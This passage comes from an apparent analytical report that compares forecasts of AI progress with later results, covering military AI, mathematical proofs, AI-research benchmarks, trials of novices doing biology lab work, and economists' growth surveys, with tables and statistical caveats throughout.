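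The experts mentioned human performance mainly when explaining why governments spend money on AI. They said that investment in AI weapons was driven by the belief that they will outperform soldiers, which Favaro and colleagues describe as "not necessarily accurate". Several experts doubted that the weapons would perform as well as their advocates expect. For cyber operations, the main motive for using AI was that people can't watch entire networks continuously. For command and intelligence, the experts listed AI's weak judgment among the barriers.

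### How older military forecasts turned out

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) scored studies from the 1990s that looked ahead to 2020. According to Favaro and colleagues, Kott and Perconti rated the overall accuracy as relatively high. The forecasts were less accurate for technologies that gather and process information, a category that includes AI, than for those with mainly physical effects.

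This fits the poor record of predictions about human-level AI that Armstrong and Sotala found. It is a reason to trust the Hamburg experts more on hypersonic missiles than on AI for command and intelligence, but it doesn't show which way to adjust the AI dates, since a less accurate forecast can be too early or too late.

The defense analyst Michael O'Hanlon had more success with computing. In 2000, he predicted that only two of 29 areas of military technology, computer hardware and software, would see revolutionary change by 2020. In 2018, he judged most of his estimates correct, but he was assessing his own work, and "revolutionary" is open to interpretation. Predicting which areas will change most is also easier than predicting when a machine will reach a given level of skill.

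### What a direct question would need

A survey could ask directly about military superiority if its designers specified the job, the human opponents and the conditions. They could ask when an AI-flown fighter will win more than half of its mock dogfights against top instructors in the same type of aircraft, or when experienced officers will prefer AI-written campaign plans to those of a human staff, without knowing who wrote which. Respondents could then give the years by which they see a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of each happening, as they did for AGI.

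Commanders would be the hardest to compare with AI. Wars don't repeat under the same conditions, so nobody can see how a human would have done in the AI's place. Wargames allow repeated comparisons, but a program may win by exploiting the game's rules in ways that would fail in a real war. For all three jobs, militaries may also keep secret the results needed to score the forecasts.

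## Mathematics and AI research: forecasts compared with results

Mathematics offers the clearest test of the surveys so far because proofs are either right or wrong and mathematicians publish them. In 2026, AI solved problems of a kind that respondents in 2023 had not expected it to solve until about 2050. Forecasts about AI research are harder to score because most of them concern whole projects or jobs.

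### Dates from 2023 and 2025

The 2023 AI Impacts survey asked about five tasks in mathematics and machine learning research, and about the occupation of AI researcher. In their preprint, Grace and colleagues give most of the forecasts as a number of years from 2023; the table shows these as dates.

| Work | What the machine has to do | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | Match the best human entrants in a hard contest for undergraduates | By 2033 |
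| Replicate a machine learning paper | Repeat a study from a leading conference with no further human input | 2035 |
| Write a machine learning paper | Turn a one-sentence research question into a study and a paper good enough for a leading conference | 2042 |
| Publishable theorems | Routinely think up and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2045 |
| Long-unsolved problem | Solve one from a list, with no further human input | 2050 |
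| AI researcher | Do the whole job better and more cheaply than people | Between 2053 and 2116 |

The last entry is a range because the survey's chart shows only that the date falls between the dates for surgeon and full automation of labor.

The forecasts for mathematics hardly changed after the release of ChatGPT. Among respondents who gave years, Grace and colleagues found that the expected wait for publishable theorems was almost the same in 2023 as in 2022, with a margin of error of about plus or minus seven years. They detected no change in the expected wait for the Putnam competition. The expected wait for AI researchers, by contrast, fell by about 22 years, with a confidence interval from 9 to 35. AI Impacts puts the fall in the combined forecast at 25 years. Respondents also skipped the question about AI researchers most often, and about one in ten of those asked for a year left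 it blank.

LEAP's second wave, in 2025, was about AI in science. One question concerned the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000 as the most important in mathematics. Mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the survey. According to Murphy and colleagues, the median expert forecast was a 20 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve another by 2030, and a 60 percent chance by 2040. Experts disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter above 81 percent and another quarter below 30 percent.

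The panel also forecast scores on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. The median expert expected AI to solve 75 percent of them by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50 percent. Twenty-three percent of experts had a central forecast of 90 percent or more.

### What AI proved in 2026

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. The proof covers half of a Millennium Prize problem, and the other half, known as the mass gap, was still open in late November.

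A complete proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, came in November 2026. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. It concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero. These points determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

There was similar news that month in theoretical computer science, which is close to mathematics. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes an AI-generated proof about how fast a computer can multiply two large tables of numbers. According to the proof, the number of steps for tables with n rows and n columns grows as n to the power of 2.25. Decades of human work had lowered the best known exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2.

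In the same week, Khanna, Putterman and Song posted a fast method for finding the lowest-weight set of links that connects a network, a problem that had been open for decades. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes their statement that AI produced the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention." Their part was to verify, simplify and clarify.

### Which questions these results settle

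LEAP's question is the easiest to settle because it only requires AI to give substantial assistance. The Riemann proof meets that condition four years before the first of the panel's two dates and 14 years before the second. The Yang–Mills proof would not have been enough by itself because half of the problem remains unsolved.

The AI Impacts question about long-unsolved problems allows less human help but a wider range of problems. The machine has to solve a problem from a list "without more input from humans", and the Millennium Prize problems are only examples of what the list could include. The matrix multiplication exponent, which had been open for decades, would be a reasonable entry.

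The condition about human input is harder to apply. Published mathematics doesn't count as further input, since every mathematician builds on it. The committee that examined the Yang–Mills proof complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it, but this doesn't show that the system lacked autonomy. A person would be giving input by steering the system toward a promising method halfway through, or by sending back a flawed draft with a hint. The "minimal" intervention in the network result also counts as some input.

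However, the survey called a task feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it within a year. OpenAI already had a system that generated the matrix multiplication proof, so it could very likely build one within a year that solves some problem on a long list without help. By this standard, AI reached the milestone in 2026 or will very soon, about 24 years earlier than the survey forecast.

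The Putnam question is also settled, for a similar reason. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, in July 2025. Systems able to prove results that eluded professionals for decades could surely match the best undergraduates on problems that have known solutions and are meant to be solved in hours. They could do so at least seven years before the survey's ten-year window ends.

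It is less clear whether AI has reached the milestone for publishable theorems, even though respondents expected it five years before the solution of a long-unsolved problem. The machine must produce them "routinely and autonomously", generating the theorems as well as the proofs. Bernhard Riemann had already stated his hypothesis, so the AI did not have to generate it. The matrix multiplication result comes closer to meeting the requirement, because nobody had conjectured the right exponent with any confidence and the work involved finding the value as well as proving it. Still, a few celebrated results can't show that a system does this routinely.

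The respondents may have ranked the two tasks by how impressive each would be if a person did it. A mathematician who solves a famous problem has usually published many ordinary theorems first. An AI laboratory can instead direct a great deal of computing at one precisely stated problem and check the answer by machine. It has no similar way to check whether a new question will interest other mathematicians.

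### The tournament's first scores

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides a broader record of forecasts. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports the scores.

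Four of the questions were about AI performance. MATH is a collection of competition problems, MMLU tests knowledge of dozens of academic subjects with multiple-choice questions, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long passages. The fourth question was about a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
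|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. But the Olympiad result alone is weak evidence of whether either group was well *calibrated*, meaning that events it gives a 10 percent chance happen about 10 percent of the time. If someone correctly gave each of 38 unrelated events a 2.3 percent chance, there would still be a 59 percent chance of at least one happening.

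Four misses in the same direction are stronger evidence than one, but how much stronger depends on whether they are independent. If they were, the chance of all four would be the product of the individual chances, or about 1 in 500 under the experts' forecasts and 1 in 32,000 under the superforecasters'. The results would then favor the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1.

The four results were not independent, because the same improvement in language models helped with all of them. If a single breakthrough had decided all four, so that Olympiad gold guaranteed the other three, the chance of all four would equal the chance of gold, which experts put at 8.6 percent and superforecasters at 2.3 percent. The evidence would then favor the experts by less than 4 to 1. The true ratio probably lies between this and the ratio under independence, which is enough to prefer the experts' numbers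 on AI benchmarks but not to say by how much.

On the climate questions, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but their forecasts were more accurate only in AI, where progress was fast. They may have understood AI better, or specialists may tend to be hopeful about the technology they work on.

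Across all the questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still didn't beat the trend rule. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly, which helped both rules.

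Participants' accuracy on these questions also had no clear relationship with their long-run views. The most accurate quarter did not give systematically higher or lower risks of catastrophe by 2100 than the least accurate. So far, the tournament gives little support for adopting the long-run dates of the best short-run forecasters. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9 percent chance and superforecasters 1 percent.

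### Why early answers mislead

The Riemann proof also has to be scored with care, because in 2026 LEAP's question about 2040 could only be settled as "yes". It is settled that way as soon as AI helps to solve a problem, but it can't be settled as "no" until the end of 2040. If a perfectly calibrated panel gave a 60 percent chance to each of ten unrelated events by 2040, about six would happen. A reviewer in 2026 might find that two had already happened and none had been ruled out, and wrongly conclude that the panel had been too cautious.

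The tournament's benchmark questions largely avoid this problem. Forecasters predicted the score AI would reach, so a low score would have settled a question as clearly as a high one.

A median date also leaves some probability of an early result. The survey's median wait for solving a long-unsolved problem was 27 years. If the wait follows an exponential distribution with that median, the probability of success within three years is 1 − 2^(−3/27), or about 7 percent. Similarly, if LEAP's median expert spread the 20 percent probability for 2030 evenly over the period, about 5 percent fell before December 2026.

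Both groups were therefore surprised, but neither had called the event impossible. The Olympiad medal, the MATH scores and the proofs of 2026 together suggest that forecasters underestimated AI in mathematics, because all three came earlier than the typical forecast in different surveys with different respondents. But all three resulted from the rapid improvement of the models, so they can't show how well the same forecasters would predict progress in robots or drug trials.

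### A coding benchmark with 15 problems

LEAP's fourth wave, from November 20 to December 20, 2025, covered AI research and development. The institute wrote the questions to learn what the panel thought of some experts' view that AI will soon improve AI, making further progress faster. The question closest to a measure of ability was about a score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems.

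In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best score to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent within weeks of the survey closing.

A reader's comment below the announcement makes the miss look smaller. The section had 15 problems at the time, and the four leading models had each solved just one, while GPT-5.2 solved five. The difference between the forecasts for 2026 and 2030 was therefore about three problems. A model that solves 15 percent of such problems in the long run would still solve five or more out of 15 about 6 percent of the time. Luck also tends to raise the best score, because it is picked from the results of many models.

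The comment is a good reason not to say that AI advanced five years in a month. The forecast for 2030 was still too low, because the institute will record at least 33 percent for this question even if later problems turn out to be harder. A quarter of the superforecasters had predicted a score of 60 percent or higher by 2030, although superforecasters as a group were the more cautious forecasters in the tournament.

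### Eighteen people on faster AI progress

In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters more directly what would happen if AI took over AI research. The main question was whether AI progress would become at least three times as fast before 2029.

The survey measured progress in *effective compute*, which combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in method. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result, effective compute has risen fourfold. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023.

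Because growth compounds, tripling its speed is a bigger change than it sounds. If effective compute had been growing tenfold every year, it would have grown a millionfold in six years. To grow that much in two years, it would have to grow a thousandfold each year, not thirtyfold. The two years must also end before 2029, so the faster growth must start by the beginning of 2027.

The median expert gave this a 20 percent chance and the median superforecaster 8 percent. Both groups thought that improvements made after a model's initial training were the most likely to speed up, and that a large acceleration in physical computing was unlikely.

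The participants then answered again, assuming that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent, while the experts' changed little, to 20.5 percent. Most of the disagreement about acceleration disappeared, which suggests that the groups had differed mainly about how soon AI would be able to do such projects.

The overall chance a person gives to acceleration can't be lower than the chance that AI masters month-long projects multiplied by the chance of acceleration if it does. A superforecaster who gave 8 percent overall and 18 percent on the assumption that AI masters such projects could therefore put the chance of it doing so in time at no more than about 44 percent (0.08 ÷ 0.18). For an expert who gave 20 and 20.5 percent, the limit is about 98 percent.

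Experts and superforecasters would have changed their forecasts little if AI had succeeded on RE-Bench, a benchmark of day-long research tasks, because many already expected AI to beat people on it by 2027. One participant doubted that it captured novelty and open-ended planning, which seemed to matter most for faster progress. But if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought a threefold acceleration in progress was more likely than not. Some superforecasters were still much more skeptical.

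METR calls these results suggestive, and the sample is too small to support a stronger conclusion. With eight experts, the median is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth answers, so it can shift if one person changes their answer. Only five of the eight had a relevant advanced degree or research experience in machine learning, and all had some experience of forecasting AI, so they may not think like AI researchers in general. Participants' written explanations also suggest that they interpreted the threefold acceleration in different ways.

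METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. This is the closest published evidence, but it does not settle the question because it covers only one company's models on well-specified tasks and does not measure effective compute.

### Choosing experiments and doing the whole job

*Research taste*, the ability to tell which experiments are worth running, seemed likely to stay human for longer than other parts of research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested it on eight open-ended AI research problems. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same separate coding agent ran every experiment, which kept differences in programming skill from affecting the comparison.

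Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as that standard, so its performance on this narrow ability was superhuman in the strict sense. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that pace, models would have gone from matching the best humans to a 2.3-fold advantage in less than four months.

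The result suggests that the survey's date of 2042 for writing a machine learning paper is much too late. In that task, the machine is given a one-sentence research question and has to design a study, run it, interpret the results and write them up. TasteVal covers design and interpretation, arguably the hardest steps. Replicating a published paper, which the survey dated to 2035, should be easier because the original researchers have already designed the study. TasteVal does not officially confirm either milestone, since it did not require a finished paper and no conference reviewer judged one.

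These tests cover only part of an AI researcher's job, because somebody else chose the problem in all of them. A working researcher also has to decide which problems deserve a year of effort, notice when a result is suspiciously good, persuade colleagues to share computing time, and drop a project that isn't working. The survey's date is for the whole job, so one essential part that machines do badly is enough to delay it.

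Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it reports that none met the standard it expects of employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious fault in systems that are supposed to check themselves.

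These findings are compatible with TasteVal's, because a model can choose excellent experiments for a well-defined question and still be poor at judging which of twenty results belongs in the summary. The proofs of 2026 answered extremely well-defined questions, since a computer can check every step. Epoch AI's staff, however, had to read the models' reports and grade them by hand.

Research can speed up before the whole job is automated. If AI did two-thirds of a researcher's work almost instantly and a person still had to do the remaining third, each researcher could finish three times as many projects. If people still had to do half of the work, output could at most double. A laboratory could therefore become several times more productive while "AI researcher", as the 2023 survey defines it, remained an occupation that machines could not take over.

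## Biology: one forecast too slow and one too fast

Forecasters mostly underestimated AI in mathematics, but two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute show a more mixed record in biology. In the 2025 study, most respondents thought AI would not match a team of top virologists on a written test until after 2030. A model had done so by April 2025. In the 2026 study, forecasters predicted how well beginners would do at laboratory tasks with help from language models. They expected the models to help far more than the models appear to have helped.

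### A written test for virologists

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters on how the risk of a human-caused epidemic would change if AI gained certain abilities, and when AI would gain them. One such ability was outperforming "the top-performing team out of five teams of virologists" on the Virology Capabilities Test, according to the institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median respondent expected this after 2030. Across all the abilities in the survey, most experts thought the likely dates fell between 2030 and 2040.

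OpenAI's o3 model had reached the threshold by April 2025, within months of the survey. The institute sometimes writes "match" instead of "outperform", but this difference in wording can't explain an error of more than five years.

The test has 322 questions about practical problems in virology experiments, and about two-thirds include an image. SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, dropped any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web, according to its *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. Virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions chosen to fit their specialties. The o3 model scored 43.8 percent on the whole test and beat 94 percent of the virologists on the questions they had answered.

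The best of five teams is a demanding standard. If team scores followed a bell curve, the best of five would on average score about 1.2 standard deviations above the typical team. Beating it comes close to strictly superhuman performance, though only on a written test whose correct answers are those a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio suspects the models do well because they have absorbed the pooled opinion of the whole field, which no individual virologist has done.

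Some of the forecasting error may have come from misjudging how well virologists would do on the test. When respondents gave their dates, nobody had measured how well teams scored. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a grant to study this in March 2025. Respondents therefore had to guess the human score as well as how fast AI would improve. Someone who imagined the best team scoring 80 percent would have given a late date even if they had predicted AI progress perfectly. SecureBio had also expected individual virologists to do better than they did.

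Respondents may also have misjudged how capable AI already was. SecureBio found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, beat the median virologist. When the experts answered, AI only had to improve from that level to the level of the best team.

### What 27 and 5 percent measure

The second study concerned a randomized trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on a set of tasks for eight weeks in summer 2025. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The main measure was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks.

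Before the results came out, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts predicted that share for each group. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports these medians. The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

| | Internet only | Language models and internet | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
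| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The 27 percent is the predicted success rate of the people who had language models, and the 5 percent is their actual rate. The improvement from language models is the difference in success rate between people with and without them, so the summary by Parry and colleagues mislabels both figures when it presents them as "how much LLMs would improve performance". The forecasters' medians imply a gain of about 15 percentage points, while the group with language models did 1.4 points worse, a difference small enough to be chance.

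Superforecasters came closest to both success rates and virologists were furthest off, with the biosecurity experts' medians in between. The virologists' main mistake was overestimating beginners. They expected 30 percent to succeed without any AI, more than four times the actual share. They expected a smaller relative gain from the models than the superforecasters did, one-third compared with a doubling.

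The ranking is also uncertain. None of the group differences that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant. When they repeatedly redrew the sample at random, the three groups kept the same order in just over three-quarters of the draws. Superforecasters had also given lower forecasts for AI than the experts in the 2022 tournament, and were less accurate as a result. Low forecasts are more accurate when AI falls short of expectations, so the trial can't show that superforecasters understood the subject better.

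### Good advice and finished work

The o3 model had outscored most virologists at diagnosing failed experiments. Yet a few months later, beginners who could consult o3 and other leading models completed the core tasks no more often than those who couldn't.

These results are compatible because the test and the trial measured different things. On the test, a model received a clear question from an expert and had to answer it correctly. In the trial, a beginner had to notice the problem, describe it, recognize a bad answer and then do the work by hand. Hong and colleagues point out that a novice may not know enough to spot a wrong suggestion or ask a better question, as an expert can. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in text.

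The trial's main measure also required success at every stage. Hong and colleagues found that 69 percent of the group with language models completed the first core task, compared with 55 percent of the group without them. If that advantage had lasted through the remaining stages and nothing else had changed, the overall success rate would have risen from 6.6 to about 8.2 percent, which is roughly one extra person in a group of 77.

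The models look more useful if the same trial is judged by how far people got. Hong and colleagues split the work into 22 steps, and on 21 of them a larger share of the group with language models completed the step. A forecast that AI would help beginners get further would probably have been right, but one that it would help many more of them finish would have been wrong.

"Practical success" could also mean laboratory work that isn't carried out by a beginner. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes three experiments in which instructions written by an OpenAI model successfully directed a laboratory robot. A forecast about what AI can get done in a laboratory therefore has to specify who or what carries out the AI's instructions.

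The people who predicted too late a date for the virology test and those who predicted too high a success rate in the trial answered separate surveys, so the opposite errors could partly reflect who took part. The questions also differed in form, since the 2025 question asked for a date and the 2026 question for a percentage. A proper comparison would need one survey that asked the same people for both kinds of forecast, about the same models and the same date. It could ask what a model will score on the virology test and what share of beginners will complete a set of tasks with and without it.

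Practical trials are rarer than tests, partly because they take so long. The trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to a co-author writing for METR. AI companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

### Sample, date and models

Only nine people in the trial completed all three core tasks, four with language models and five without. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4 percent with models and 18.8 percent without, so they were even more optimistic than the forecasters.

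The forecast of a 27 percent success rate with language models was clearly too high. If that had been the true rate, about 21 people would have finished, and the chance of four or fewer finishing would have been about one in a million. The evidence on how much the models helped compared with the other group is weaker because so few people succeeded. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the forecasters' 2.3. The organizers calculated that a trial with so few successes would miss an effect of the predicted size more than a quarter of the time.

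Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks to get a more precise estimate, which suggests that language models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes only that a large effect on finishing all three tasks is unlikely.

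The participants may not have used the models as well as they could have. They had four hours of training, and 40 percent of those with access never uploaded an image, although images could have helped with troubleshooting. But those who used the models more did no better on the one task with enough successes to check. Safety filters can't explain the result either, because the models ran without them.

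The models were often wrong. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks for one task. The original analysis counted 56 people with language models as having completed a planning step that needs no manual skill, but the review found that only 29 had used a workable plan in their last attempt. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate at the manual stage may have been as high as 41 percent (12 of 29) instead of 21 percent (12 of 56). The higher figure may overstate how well the others would have done with a workable plan, since people who planned well were perhaps also better in the laboratory. It still suggests that bad advice, and not just a lack of laboratory practice, held many participants back.

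According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The forecasts were about mid-2025 models, so this improvement doesn't make them any more accurate, but it does mean the trial is a poor guide to how much help a beginner would get now.

### Revised views

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the results, saw one another's forecasts and answered again. One question asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. Unlike the security specialists' rankings of threats, these probabilities can be compared over time. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Parry and colleagues write that "most forecasters" lowered their estimate slightly, but by their own count 26 of the 65 did so, 30 made no change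 and nine raised it.

The forecasters also gave answers that were closer together than before. They saw the result and their colleagues' views at the same time, so the survey can't separate the effect of the evidence from that of a wish to stay near the group.

A comparison with the 2025 study raises doubts about conditional forecasts. In that study, the median expert put the annual risk of an epidemic at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched the top virology team by early 2026. AI did so a year early, yet the forecasters in the later study started from 0.3 percent rather than 1.5 percent. They were mostly or entirely different people, and some may not have known about the test result. The experts in 2025 may also have treated the condition as news about AI in general. Someone who expected AI to match the team only after 2030 may raise their estimate of the risk because a match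 by 2026 would mean that AI was advancing much faster than they thought.

The later group reacted less strongly to a hypothetical practical result. If a repeat of the trial found that 25 percent succeeded with language models and 5 percent without, their median forecast for the outbreak would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 percent.

The forecasters didn't expect such a result soon. After learning the outcome, they predicted that 7 percent of the group with language models would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. The middle half of the answers for 2026 ran from 6 to 7.5 percent. In a group of 77, only five people succeeding would fall within that range, one more than in 2025. Rodriguez and colleagues say newer models no longer make some of the errors that older ones did, so the forecasters may have gone from expecting too much to expecting too little.

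## Economic effects: surveys of economists

In the biology trial, models that did well on a written test did not help many more beginners finish the work. Economists expect a similar gap between what AI can do and its practical effect across a whole country, because firms may take years to reorganize to use AI that can already do a job. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists to forecast growth. The median economist expects the US economy to grow by 3.5 percent a year in the late 2040s if AI outperforms people at most tasks by 2030, and by 2.5 percent without that assumption.

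### The survey and its medians

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took people eight hours on average. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from think tanks), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Of the economists, 43 worked on growth and technological change and 24 on AI. Only two came from a separate list of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates.

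Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 147 (3 percent) finished the survey, including some who turned out not to meet the entry criteria. The economists who took part were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited. Reweighting the answers by experience and region changed the results little, but it can't show how the laureates who didn't take part would have answered.

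Respondents read much the same slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for the end of 2030 as LEAP's panel. Economists gave the rapid one, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, a 14 percent chance on average, against 47 percent for moderate progress and 39 percent for slow. (Strictly, this was the chance that a panel of experts would call it the best match, the kind of wording that caused trouble in LEAP.)

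The survey's main device was to ask for each economic forecast more than once. Respondents first gave an outright forecast, based on everything they believed about AI and the world. They then forecast the same quantity again on the assumption that a particular scenario had come true. These are the economists' medians:

| | Recent level | 2030, outright | 2030, if rapid | 2050, outright | 2050, if rapid |
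|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Total factor productivity growth per year | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Labor productivity growth per year | 1.9% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Labor force participation | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% |

Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that extra workers and equipment don't explain, and economists often treat it as a measure of technology. Labor force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. (For 2030 in the rapid scenario, Karger and colleagues give 59.3 percent in their text and 59.1 in a chart.)

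The scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, but the 2030 growth figures cover 2025 to 2029, so the 3.3 percent is a forecast for the years leading up to such systems. Only the 2050 figures show how economists think the systems would affect growth once they exist.

The unemployment row alone understates the forecast fall in employment. Together, the last two rows show that about 60 in every 100 adults had jobs at the start of 2025, and that about 55 would have them in 2050 on the outright forecasts, or 52 in the rapid scenario. Unemployment hardly rises because most of the people without jobs would have stopped looking for work. Part of the fall is due to an aging population. Karger and colleagues attribute to AI the difference between participation in the rapid scenario and the 59.2 percent that economists expect if progress is slow, which is about 10 million people.

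The economists' outright growth forecast is also higher than other long-range forecasts. Karger and colleagues collected nine government and private forecasts for 2025 to 2029, and eight of them fall between 1.9 and 2.1 percent. For 2045 to 2049 they found two, of 1.3 and 1.6 percent, about a point below the economists' 2.5. AI can't explain the whole gap, since the economists expected 2 percent growth even with slow AI progress.

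### What an outright forecast can hide

Suppose an economist gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance, and expects growth of 5 percent a year if it comes and 2 percent if it doesn't. (These numbers are invented, as are those in the table below.) The expected growth rate is

0.20 × 5 + 0.80 × 2 = 1.0 + 1.6 = 2.6

or 2.6 percent. Anyone who saw only this figure might take the economist for a skeptic, although in the economist's view rapid progress would more than double growth.

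Here is the same economist, A, beside two others:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth if not | Expected growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 5% | 2% | 2.6% |
| B | 7% | 5% | 2% | 2.2% |
| C | 20% | 3% | 2% | 2.2% |

B and C give the same outright forecast for different reasons. B doubts that such AI will arrive, and C doubts that it would do much for growth. News of a laboratory breakthrough should therefore change B's forecast a lot and C's very little. An ordinary survey of growth forecasts would record the same answer for both.

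Karger and colleagues asked for medians instead of expected values. Medians hide even more, because they ignore how large the unlikely outcomes are. Another invented economist gives rapid progress a 14 percent chance and expects growth of 30 percent a year if it happens. Without rapid progress, this economist expects growth of around 2.3 percent, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The expected growth rate is about 6.2 percent, but the median is 2.5 percent, the same figure the typical economist gave in the survey.

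The conditional answers show that the typical economist doesn't expect rapid AI progress to cause explosive growth, which the outright median of 2.5 percent could not rule out by itself. For 2030, the medians in the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios were 2.0, 2.6 and 3.3 percent. Weighting them by the average probability assigned to each scenario gives almost exactly 2.5 percent, in line with the outright forecast.

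### Doubts about AI or about its effects

In 2025, Cunningham argued that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about how fast AI will improve, and agree on the economics. If so, most skeptics would be like B in the example. Karger and colleagues concluded that most of the disagreement among economists is the kind that separates A from C.

They reached this by splitting up the variance of the forecasts, which measures how widely they spread. They fitted a curve to each economist's answers for growth, and then pooled the curves. One can imagine drawing growth rates from the pool by picking an economist, using that person's probability to decide whether progress is rapid, and then picking a rate from the person's curve for that case. The results would differ from draw to draw for four reasons, and the table gives each one's share of the variance:

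| Source of the spread | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist is unsure about the economy, even with the scenario given | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Economists disagree about the economy in a given scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
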